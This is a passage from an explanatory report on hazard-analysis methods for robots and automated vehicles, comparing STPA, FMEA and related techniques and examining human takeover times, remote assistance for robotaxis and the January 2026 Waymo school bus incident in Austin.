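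It offers two "lenses", or sets of questions, for finding the failure modes. The human-intent lens compares what the designer intended with what the user is trying to do, under the headings use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Suppose the fetching robot's screen displays an estimated arrival time. A nurse uses it properly when she plans her next task around it. She misuses it if she treats a rough estimate as guaranteed and doesn't send anyone to collect an urgent drug. Ward staff abuse the system if they order unneeded items to keep the robot nearby. Disuse is when staff ignore the estimate because it was wrong last week.

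The machine-behaviour lens has six questions, applied here to the same estimate:

| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | One estimate in five is more than ten minutes out |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs have a pattern? | Estimates for the top floor are always too short |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | Two identical requests get different times |
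| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | One more person at the lift adds twenty minutes |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | A guess looks the same as a firm time |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the operating domain? | Estimates become meaningless during a lift repair |

The paper's worked example is an invented airport where an AI system recommends changes to the runway schedule. When an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, the air traffic controller can accept the system's proposed landing sequence or make a different one. The example draws on an incident in December 2023, in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it declared a fuel emergency.

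The analysts look at the point where the controller sees the machine's recommendation. They restate the general failure "output is unstable" as "the recommended sequence is changing frequently". They divide a second failure, that the controller cannot understand the output in time, into two specific ones: the recommendation makes no sense to the controller, or it takes too long to work out.

Tracing an incomprehensible recommendation backwards gives two possible causes. The system may be working with data from the edge of its domain, which is a robustness problem, or small changes in the input may keep reordering the sequence, which is a stability problem. Tracing forwards to the effects shows that the controller loses the help the system was meant to give. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the system (disuse) or follow it without understanding it (misuse).

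To counter this, Larwood and colleagues suggest training controllers to have a realistic level of trust, and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance. For simple cases of instability, they mention hysteresis, using different thresholds for switching on and off. A light that turns green above 55% and goes back to red only below 45% will not flicker when the value hovers around 50%.

The airport example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, so nobody knows yet whether the method finds hazards that a good STPA would miss. Larwood and colleagues present the method as an addition to human-factors and system-safety work.

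### How the methods compare

The main argument against component-based methods is that an analyst who looks for failures overlooks accidents in which nothing fails. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) gives the example of warehouse robots that each behave correctly but together end up in deadlock. According to *STPA Primer*, STPA finds every cause that the other techniques find, and more.

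Some support for this comes from nuclear power. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), a slide presentation on digital instrumentation and control, reports a blind test in which STPA identified the problem behind a real incident in a plant's flow-control system. No component had failed in that incident. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many flaws STPA itself misses. Sulaman and colleagues add that people who helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA.

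*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The 21 participants were students, in three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different technique for each system. The experimenters counted the software safety requirements in the groups' final reports.

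| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all requirement types | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |
| Share of requirements per hour | 16% | 21% | 23% |

STPA came out ahead, and the differences in the first row were statistically significant. Its lead over FMEA is much smaller in the last row, which divides the first by the time taken. However, the sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time. The study also had only three group reports for each technique, from people with little experience of safety analysis. The experimenters measured each technique against all the requirements the groups had reported between them, so a requirement that every group missed did not count against any technique.

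Sulaman and colleagues found less difference between STPA and FMEA. One of them applied STPA to a car's forward collision-avoidance system, and another later applied FMEA using the same documents, without looking at the STPA results. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. The paper reports 13 in common, but its mapping matches 11 STPA hazards to 13 FMEA ones, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two FMEA entries. That leaves 11 hazards found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA.

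Two of the 11 involved interactions between components. None of the 8 did, and six of them involved component failures. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. Neither method found a hazard from human error, perhaps because the system needs so little human input. With only one analyst per method, though, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. This matters because some of these methods have low reliability, as Potts, Anderson and colleagues note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014).

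The eight hazards are evidence against the claim that STPA covers everything the other techniques do. An STPA analyst could in principle have found all of them as causal scenarios, but this one did not. Working from a list of parts helps analysts remember to consider component failures.

FMEA also supports numerical estimates, but only for faults that occur at a measurable rate. STPA has no step for ranking what it finds. If tests show that a brake fails once in 100,000 stops, and the robot stops 200 times a day, the hospital should expect about 0.7 brake failures a year and can decide how often to replace the lining. The unit mismatch can't be estimated this way, because it affects every command from the first day.

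Most other comparisons recommend combining methods. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) assesses the four methods on an automatic emergency brake to judge how applicable they are to autonomous vehicles, and discusses combining them. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites a comparison on mobile robots in which STPA did better than bowtie analysis, which diagrams an event's causes and consequences, but the researchers still recommended using both.

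### Learned components and language-model assistants

Learned components make the causal scenarios harder to write. An engineer can read a conventional planner's rules and see why it might drive at someone, but a network trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards over many trials, has no such rules. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to this case. The analyst defines losses and hazards as usual, then looks for dangerous scenarios by experimenting with the trained agent instead of reasoning from the control structure. The developers retrain the agent to handle those scenarios and repeat the process. This seems a reasonable substitute, but it can find only the scenarios that the experiments reach. Retraining also changes the controller, so scenarios that were safe before need retesting.

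STPA involves a lot of paperwork, and language models can take over some of it. The fetching robot's control structure has 13 commands, which gives 52 combinations of command and unsafe type before anyone has written a causal scenario. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present free software in which language models complete parts of an analysis and trace the links between its entries. They report high accuracy on STPA models that engineers and researchers built for real systems.

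*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools go wrong. The tools cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", and keep no record linking a prompt to the result. The researchers treated this kind of tool as a hazardous system, ran an STPA on it, and built the resulting safeguards into their own tool. For example, it will not produce a PDF or send an email while its automatic checks report errors, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

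The tool also prevents the language model from skipping combinations. Ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and unsafe type, and the model must either fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, this produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the model also drafts the control structure, and an interface missing from the draft gets no slots. Because a full table can still omit the nurse, this part of the work needs a person who has walked the route.

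Agreement between models is also a poor check on completeness, because models that agree may all have missed the same hazard. Agreement is hard to measure, too. An early version of the tool compared entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words helped, but it still gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a comparison by meaning. Tetteh and colleagues showed that their principles raised the tool's mean safety score on adversarial prompts from 1.03 to 1.85, but that test did not measure how many real hazards an analysis finds.

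### Choosing and combining methods

Many teams use only one method. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, of which 48 used FMEA and only 12 used two techniques. One method is probably not enough for a machine like the fetching robot, because none of the tables above contains all three problems described at the start.

A sensible order is to start with STPA on the whole control structure, because it shows which commands can hurt someone and in what situation. The analyst can then apply guide words to the messages where timing or values matter. FMEA can focus on the brake, the bumper and the emergency stop, which are the hardware here that has to work when everything else has gone wrong. If failure rates are available, the analyst can also add an unsafe control action to a fault tree alongside the hardware failures to see which combinations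 lead to harm.

Teams may have reasons to depart from this order. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes HAZOP as easier to carry out and communicate than STPA, which matters a lot when half the participants are nurses. The MammoBot team used SHARD for technical faults and STPA for human actions. This avoided duplicate work, but it also means the project offers no comparison of how much each method finds. A team new to STPA can start small. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) advises AI companies to assign one or two people to a single threat, and estimates that someone already working in system safety can learn the method within a few weeks.

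### Ranking the findings

A robot that has never worked in a hospital has no accident record there, so most of the probabilities in its analysis are guesses. The RPN combines these guesses into one number, which hides how uncertain they are. On the scale that Sulaman and colleagues use, an occurrence score of 1 stands for a probability of 0.01% and a score of 5 for 50%, so a 5,000-fold increase in probability raises the RPN only fivefold. Because the scores are multiplied, a low score can also offset a high one. In their table, an attacker impersonating a measuring device has the maximum severity of 5 but an RPN of only 15, and they call the RPN misleading in such cases.

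Confusion about the direction of a scale can also distort the ranking of faults. The same paper defines a detectability score of 5 as a very high chance of detecting the cause, but in its worked example it gives a 4 to a fault that is hard to detect. An analyst who followed the definition would give hard-to-detect faults low scores and so rank them too low.

Stefanakos and colleagues sorted hazards into four levels by how severe and immediate the consequences would be, without using probabilities. "High" means a direct or credible path to harm, "medium" a condition that could develop into one, and "low" a contained problem that mainly degrades the service. The lowest level, "annoyance", covers delays and mild anxiety. This scale is crude, but a team can usually agree on it. But the losses have to be specific enough to tell hazards apart. In the radiotherapy analysis, all twelve hazards can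 lead to reputational damage, which therefore doesn't help rank them.

Within a level, it makes sense to deal first with hazards that have no second safeguard and leave people little time to react. The unit mismatch therefore comes before the worn brake, because it makes the robot move four times too fast on its first trip, while the brake lining wears gradually and an inspection can catch the wear.

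### When to stop

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that one could assess a method by comparing the causes it identified with the hazards that occurred over a system's lifetime, but that such studies are difficult to carry out.

At a minimum, every combination of command and unsafe type, or of message and guide word, needs either an entry or a written reason for having none. However, Sulaman and colleagues cite the rule that a top-down analysis can stop refining a cause once there is an effective countermeasure. If an independent limiter cuts the motor's power above 0.6 metres per second, the team doesn't need to find every bug that could make the robot go too fast. It still needs to analyse the limiter, which may rely on the same wheel-speed sensor as the drive unit.

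Two analysts working separately can also give a rough idea of how much is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same formula works for hazards. If the analysts find n₁ and n₂ hazards, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

If two people each find 20 hazards at an interface and 16 of them are the same, the estimated total is 25. Together they have found 24, so further searching will probably turn up little. If only 8 are the same, the estimated total is 50, and they have found 32.

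In the collision-avoidance study, merging the duplicate entries leaves 22 hazards from STPA and 19 from FMEA, with 11 in common. The estimated total is 38, of which the two analysts found 30. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that each analyst's chance of finding a hazard is independent of whether the other found it. If the two methods have different blind spots, the estimate will be too high. Hazards that are difficult for everyone to find, which worry safety engineers most, will make it too low.

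The analysis also has to be redone when the design changes. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that a difference between the analysed design and the finished machine can greatly reduce the analysis's value. If the drive unit's maker releases software that coasts to a halt instead of braking when the link drops, every entry based on a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared has to be rechecked.

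## Passing decisions between machines and people

Some of the fetching robot's commands are unsafe only because of what a person believed at the time. A nurse presses "pause" and walks away, expecting the robot to stay put. A remote helper tells it that the floor ahead is dry, based on a picture taken before somebody spilled a jug there. In both cases a decision passes between a person and a machine. The designer has to settle who may decide what, what the person sees, how long they have to answer, and what the machine does if the answer is wrong or never comes.

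Naming a person as the backup helps only if that person can do the job, and automation makes the job harder in several ways that psychologists have measured.

### What automation does to the people beside it

Mode confusion happens when someone acts correctly for a state the machine is not in. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One explanation the French investigators considered was that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in its other descent mode, where "33" in the same display window meant 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep.

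Cars can cause similar confusion by warning the driver too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars at the limits of their lane-keeping. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who assumes, without a warning, that the car is still steering therefore has about half a second to take over before it leaves the lane. The fetching robot's ten-second pause has the same defect, though a countdown on its screen would probably fix it.

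Over-reliance has a different cause, which is limited attention. People attend to the tasks that seem to need it and stop checking a machine that has been right so far. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers do two flying tasks by hand while an automatic monitor watched the engines. The volunteers caught only about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four fifths when it varied. When they had no other task, they caught failures efficiently in both conditions. A nurse with six patients has to divide attention, much as the volunteers did when they were also flying.

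Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, and it often follows a visible error. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The hospital staff who gave up on unreliable robots may have been right, but people can also keep avoiding a system after its faults have been fixed.

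Vigilance declines even in people who have nothing else to do. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. This decline matters for people whose job is to monitor robots. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. The shuttle company May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

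People lose skills they don't practice. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014 and found their hand-flying mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with the mental work that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing failures. The lack of practice is extreme for remote assistants. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has a tool for nudging a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, nobody has ever used it outside training, so drills are the operators' only practice with it.

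One way to avoid the loss of vigilance that comes with long periods of monitoring is to involve people only when a machine needs help. Waymo's agents don't monitor cars but answer questions from whichever car needs help next. The drawback is that an agent who hasn't been watching has to understand the scene from scratch, in a hurry.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have studied handovers to an unprepared person most closely in cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The driver does something else until the car issues a request, and the researchers time the response. Their results depend heavily on which action they count as the response. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* timed drivers up to their first active input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* separately measured the time to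 press a takeover button and the time then taken to regain control of the car.

| Study and interval | Takeovers | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender study: request to first input | 304 | 3.98 s | 1.85 s | 1.10–16.30 s |
| Visibility study: request to button | 540 | 3.12 s | 0.62 s | 1.95–5.55 s |
| Visibility study: button to control | 540 | 3.89 s | 2.81 s | 0.05–21.20 s |

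The gender study found no significant difference between men (4.10 seconds) and women (3.82 seconds). In the visibility study, nearly everyone pressed the button promptly, and the long delays came afterwards. A system that counts the button press as a completed handover would have missed those delays.

Average takeover times vary even more across studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Another 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds, perhaps because test drivers expect trouble. According to the review, times in real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators, and there is no consensus on a single figure for all situations.

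If an engineer gives drivers the gender study's mean response time of 3.98 seconds, about 41% of them will be too late, assuming the times follow a log-normal distribution (a skewed curve with a long right tail). Under the same assumption, 95% of drivers would respond within 7.5 seconds and 99% within 10.1. The slowest driver in the study needed 16.3 seconds. A log-normal distribution makes such a time very unlikely in a sample of 304, so the real tail is probably longer. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels 111 metres in 3.98 seconds, 281 metres in 10.1 seconds and 453 metres in 16.3 seconds.

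Takeover times vary with age, traffic and what the driver was doing, so a time budget that fails 1% of the time may repeatedly fail the same drowsy or elderly people. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites work by Eriksson and Stanton, who found times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical takeovers and argued that researchers should report the whole distribution. It adds that time alone doesn't measure safety, because a driver can take the wheel quickly and still misunderstand the situation.

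A time budget could also adapt to the driver. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores this in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Participants did a memory task in a simulated car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and received nine takeover requests across three levels of traffic and three versions of the task. An adaptive budget gives a busy driver more warning, but only if the car can predict the need for a takeover early enough.

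Some people won't respond to a request to take control, however much time they have. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which drivers could lie back and sleep. The car raised the backrest and announced that automation would end in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. If the driver hadn't taken over when the 30 seconds ran out, an alarm sounded and the car stopped.

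Handing a decision to a person is easier for the fetching robot, because at half a metre per second it can stop before asking. A slow answer then causes a delay instead of a collision, at least while the robot is not blocking a doorway.

### Advice and remote driving

When robotaxis call for help, they mostly use remote assistance, in which a distant person only advises, like the fetching robot's helper. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) bases its public case on this distinction, and delay does affect the two differently.

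A remote driver is part of the car's control loop. If the video arrives 300 milliseconds late, a car doing 30 miles per hour is already four metres ahead of where the driver sees it, and the driver's correction takes more time to reach the car. When a remote agent only gives advice, the network accounts for little of the delay. Waymo puts the average time from question to answer at "a matter of seconds", most of which an agent presumably spends reading the question and looking at the scene. A pedestrian can walk across a lane in that time, so the car has to check the answer against its current sensor data.

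In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the industry's secrecy, asked seven companies about this. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's account of the findings, draws on the companies' letters and follow-up correspondence.

| Company | What a remote person may do | One-way delay reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
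| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | None given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess a scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office treats the spread as evidence that each company has set its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Its criticism therefore applies most directly to Tesla, the only company in the table that lets people drive remotely in service and one of the two that gave no figure. Tesla limits the risk by letting operators take direct control only when the car is stopped or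 nearly stopped, and the software checks the connection first. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

All seven companies declined to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential, and May Mobility added that they would be misleading because companies count interventions differently. Waymo did disclose that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, which drive more than four million miles a week. That comes to at most 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile. If an average request took ten seconds, the agents could handle about one per mile, but the true rate could be a hundredth of that. Waymo therefore doesn't have one agent per car, but its staffing figures reveal little else about how often agents intervene. A regulator would need the actual rate to know how many opportunities agents have to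 give a wrong answer.

The companies mainly argue that the car can reject bad advice. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars refuse suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions. In one of its videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Zoox says its cars have a similar safeguard against advice based on an out-of-date view. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional reports no crash or near miss in which remote help played a part. In 2025, Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against an industry best practice. Waymo also reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles.

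Markey's office isn't convinced, and neither is Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the robotaxi and the remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe together. A low crash rate is evidence about their combined safety, but on its own it reveals little about rare misunderstandings between the two.

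A self-driving car that stops safely may still need someone at the scene to move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a Waymo car that couldn't handle the situation blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer got in and drove it out of the way.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented test of whether a car rejects bad advice also comes from Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, hinged signs that order traffic to wait, were out. An empty Waymo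 car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for the answer, a fourth car went by. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

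Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars over their behaviour around school buses. The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a conflict between a rule that kept a car stopped for a school bus with its signals on and a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which included school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

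Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the defect and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by then. In a letter in NHTSA's files, the district complained that five of them happened after Waymo said on 5 November that the fix was in place. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. In one of the violations, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

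The violations continued, and by late January the Austin district had recorded 23. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). Waymo refused the Austin district's request to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. The NTSB later added an incident of 25 March to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). On 9 November NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update, though Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

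Waymo maintains that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who commit thousands of school bus violations a year in Austin. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that the cars do perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. A fair comparison depends on how many stopped buses each group met, and neither side has published that number.

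### Was it human error?

The headline of the School Bus Fleet trade magazine article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) gives a cause, but according to the article's text, the NTSB has not yet determined one. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026. The agent's answer was certainly wrong, but whether "human error" is a useful explanation depends on what the agent was asked, what the agent could see and what the car did with the reply.

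The question asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" is correct if either condition is false. An agent who misses the flashing lights and an agent who mistakes the bus for another vehicle would both answer "no", so the reply doesn't show which mistake the car should check for. The NTSB doesn't mention whether the agent could choose "can't tell". The wording also hides the consequence of the answer. Here "no" allowed the car to proceed, although "no" often feels like the cautious answer. An agent who had to press a button labeled "drive past this bus" might have looked again.

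Less is known about what the agent saw. Waymo (2024) explained that agents can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, see a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and rewind. The NTSB has not reported which of these the agent used or for how long. A brief look could miss a strobing light because it is dark part of the time, though the extended stop arms should have been easier to see. Waymo has told a local broadcaster that it is running tests with the district to understand the buses' lighting patterns. Time pressure may also have contributed, since Waymo judges its agents by handling time as well as correctness.

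Markey's office suggests two other explanations that don't fit the incident well, a slow connection and an agent without a US driving licence. The car had stopped for the signals before it asked the agent, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on, so a picture delayed by several seconds would have shown much the same scene. The agent was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's overseas centres, where agents hold local licences.

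The agent is least to blame for the car's acceptance of the answer. The car had been the first vehicle to stop, so its own software had some evidence of a loading bus. Suppose that evidence gave a 90% chance that the signals were on, and that agents get such questions wrong 2% of the time. Before the answer, the odds are 9 to 1 that the signals are on. A "No" is 49 times more likely if they are off than if they are on, so it cuts the odds to 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. A careful driver who thought there was nearly a one-in-six chance that children were boarding would wait another minute. These figures are invented, and the car's real estimate may have been much lower, but the calculation shows why a car should weigh an answer against its own evidence instead of discarding that evidence.

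This also clarifies the dispute over whether cars reject bad advice. Waymo's claim that its cars refuse unsafe paths concerns things the sensors can check, such as a cyclist in the way. The path past the bus may well have been clear. The agent gave the car false information about what the law required at that moment, and a collision check can't catch that kind of error. The incident is therefore consistent with the narrow claim, but it undermines the companies' broader assurance that the car remains responsible for safety whatever the agent replies.

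The January failure also had a different cause from the recalled defect, so even a perfect repair of that defect would not have prevented it. The cars started moving again in the autumn because of a rule about not obstructing buses, whereas the January failure came from a wrong answer.

How a company treats such mistakes affects what it learns from them. Waymo's letter describes immediately decertifying agents who make mistakes and giving them remedial training. Aurora describes investigating how the error happened, which may lead it to change its tools. If the Austin question was badly designed, retraining one agent still leaves the next agent to answer the same bad question.

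### The hospital robot asks for help

The fetching robot has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It comes to a dark patch on the corridor floor and can't tell whether it is water or a worn part of the surface. The robot needs more room to stop on a wet floor, so its speed and safety margin depend on which it is. It stops and sends the remote helper a picture. The numbers that follow are invented.

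"Is the floor clear and dry?" would repeat the fault in the Austin question by combining two questions. The helper can answer a single question, such as "Is the dark patch water?", by pressing a button for "water", "not water" or "can't tell". An open question, such as "What is on the floor ahead?", lets the helper report something the designers never listed, like broken glass. But an open question takes longer to answer, and the robot then has to interpret free text. If an open answer takes 25 seconds and a button press takes 5, open answers to 40 requests a day would add about 13 minutes to the helper's work. A fair compromise is to keep the three buttons and add a fourth, "something else", that opens a voice call. The screen should also state what each answer will make the robot do, so that nobody sends it forward by accident.

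The hospital could ask for a second opinion before the robot drives on, but this helps less when both helpers are misled by the same thing. Suppose each helper wrongly answers "not water" 2% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.04% of cases. If half of the mistakes come from glare in the picture they both see, both will be wrong in about 1% of cases. Either way, the staff time doubles. A different kind of check is more useful. A nurse could look at the floor, or the robot could creep forward at 0.1 metres per second and brake gently to measure the grip. At that speed it stops within about two centimetres even on a wet floor. The drawbacks are that the trip takes longer and, if the patch is water, the robot ends up standing in it.

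Answers also need an expiry time, which should run from the moment the camera took the picture. If the clock starts when the helper replies, the answer to a request that waited a minute in a queue looks newer than it is. How long an answer stays valid depends on what it is about. "Not water" might hold for two minutes in a quiet corridor. "Nobody is coming" is out of date almost at once, and the robot should never ask a person for it, because its own sensors can check. May Mobility's system already blocks expired commands, though the company describes this as a security measure in its letter. If expiry times are short, helpers get the same question again and may start to answer it without looking. This problem is worst when many machines ask at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

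The robot may refuse any answer that would make it move, but never an order to stop. If the helper replies "not water" and the wheels then slip, the robot should slow down, keep the larger margin and display the reason. Without a reason, the helper will probably assume the message got lost and send it again. Refusals also cause delay. If the robot refuses too often, it will stand in corridors while helpers insist that the way is clear, and staff will learn to distrust it. The hospital can review the refusals each month, count how many were justified and adjust how readily the robot refuses.

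If no one answers within 60 seconds, the robot alerts the ward, and after two minutes it reverses to the last bay where it could wait without blocking anyone. Someone may need the corridor sooner, so the robot needs a handle that releases its brakes. Any member of staff can then push it aside without a login or approval from its software, although visitors can too.

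## Turning sensor data into safe movement near people

Some decisions must be made too quickly for the robot to consult a remote helper. Suppose a nurse steps out of a side room 1.5 metres ahead of the fetching robot and walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot is moving towards her at 0.5 metres per second, they will meet in about 0.7 seconds. In that time the robot has to measure where she is, work out that she is in its way, send a stop command to its wheels, and come to a halt.

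### Once around the loop

Each step from measurement to movement can introduce its own error.

| Step | Example of a mismatch | Signal that reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | A trolley has knocked the laser scanner two degrees out of line (calibration drift) | Mapped walls all appear shifted the same way |
| Time stamping | A reading has waited in a queue (stale data) | The reading's age exceeds 0.1 seconds |
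| State estimate | Software uses the camera's axes as if they were the robot's (wrong frame) | Fixed objects seem to swing when the robot turns |
| Command | The planner is too busy to send the next command (missed deadline) | A countdown timer in the drive unit runs out |
| Motor | The tray holds 9 kilograms of saline, but the controller assumes it is empty (unmodelled load) | The motors draw more current than expected |
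| Contact | The base is pushing against a foot that the scanner missed | Motor current rises while the wheels slow down |

All of these signals come from comparing one value with another, because a wrong value usually looks plausible on its own. For example, if the scanner is misaligned by two degrees, a person 3 metres away appears about 10 centimetres to one side, which is as plausible a position as the true one.

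As with a remote helper's answers, the age of a reading has to be measured from the moment the sensor took it. That age can still be wrong if the sensor's and planner's clocks are not synchronized. If the camera's clock runs 0.1 seconds ahead of the planner's, every image looks 0.1 seconds newer than it is. An image with a timestamp later than the planner's current time shows that the camera's clock is ahead.

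*Role of Reference Frames for a Safe Human–Robot Interaction* describes a workstation where a camera tracks points on a worker's body. The camera measures positions relative to itself, and software converts them to the robot's frame. If someone moved the camera without updating the conversion, both devices would still measure correctly, but the calculated distance between the worker and the robot's arm would be wrong.

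The deadlines are tighter for some machines than for others. China's first national standards for humanoid robots take effect in April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they require a robot to measure its own body's state at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. The fetching robot can manage with 20 commands a second because it has wheels and doesn't fall over if a command is late.

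Contact is the hardest step to interpret because different errors earlier in the loop can produce the same failure. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been old, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the arm may have moved too late. Engineers can tell these causes apart only if they have records from each step. The checks in the table also assume that errors are accidental, since an attacker who spoofs the sensors can make the values agree.

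### Keeping enough distance

The delays in this loop determine how far a robot has to stay from people. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops early enough that it is at a standstill before a person can reach it. The distance this takes is called the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share space with workers:

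S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

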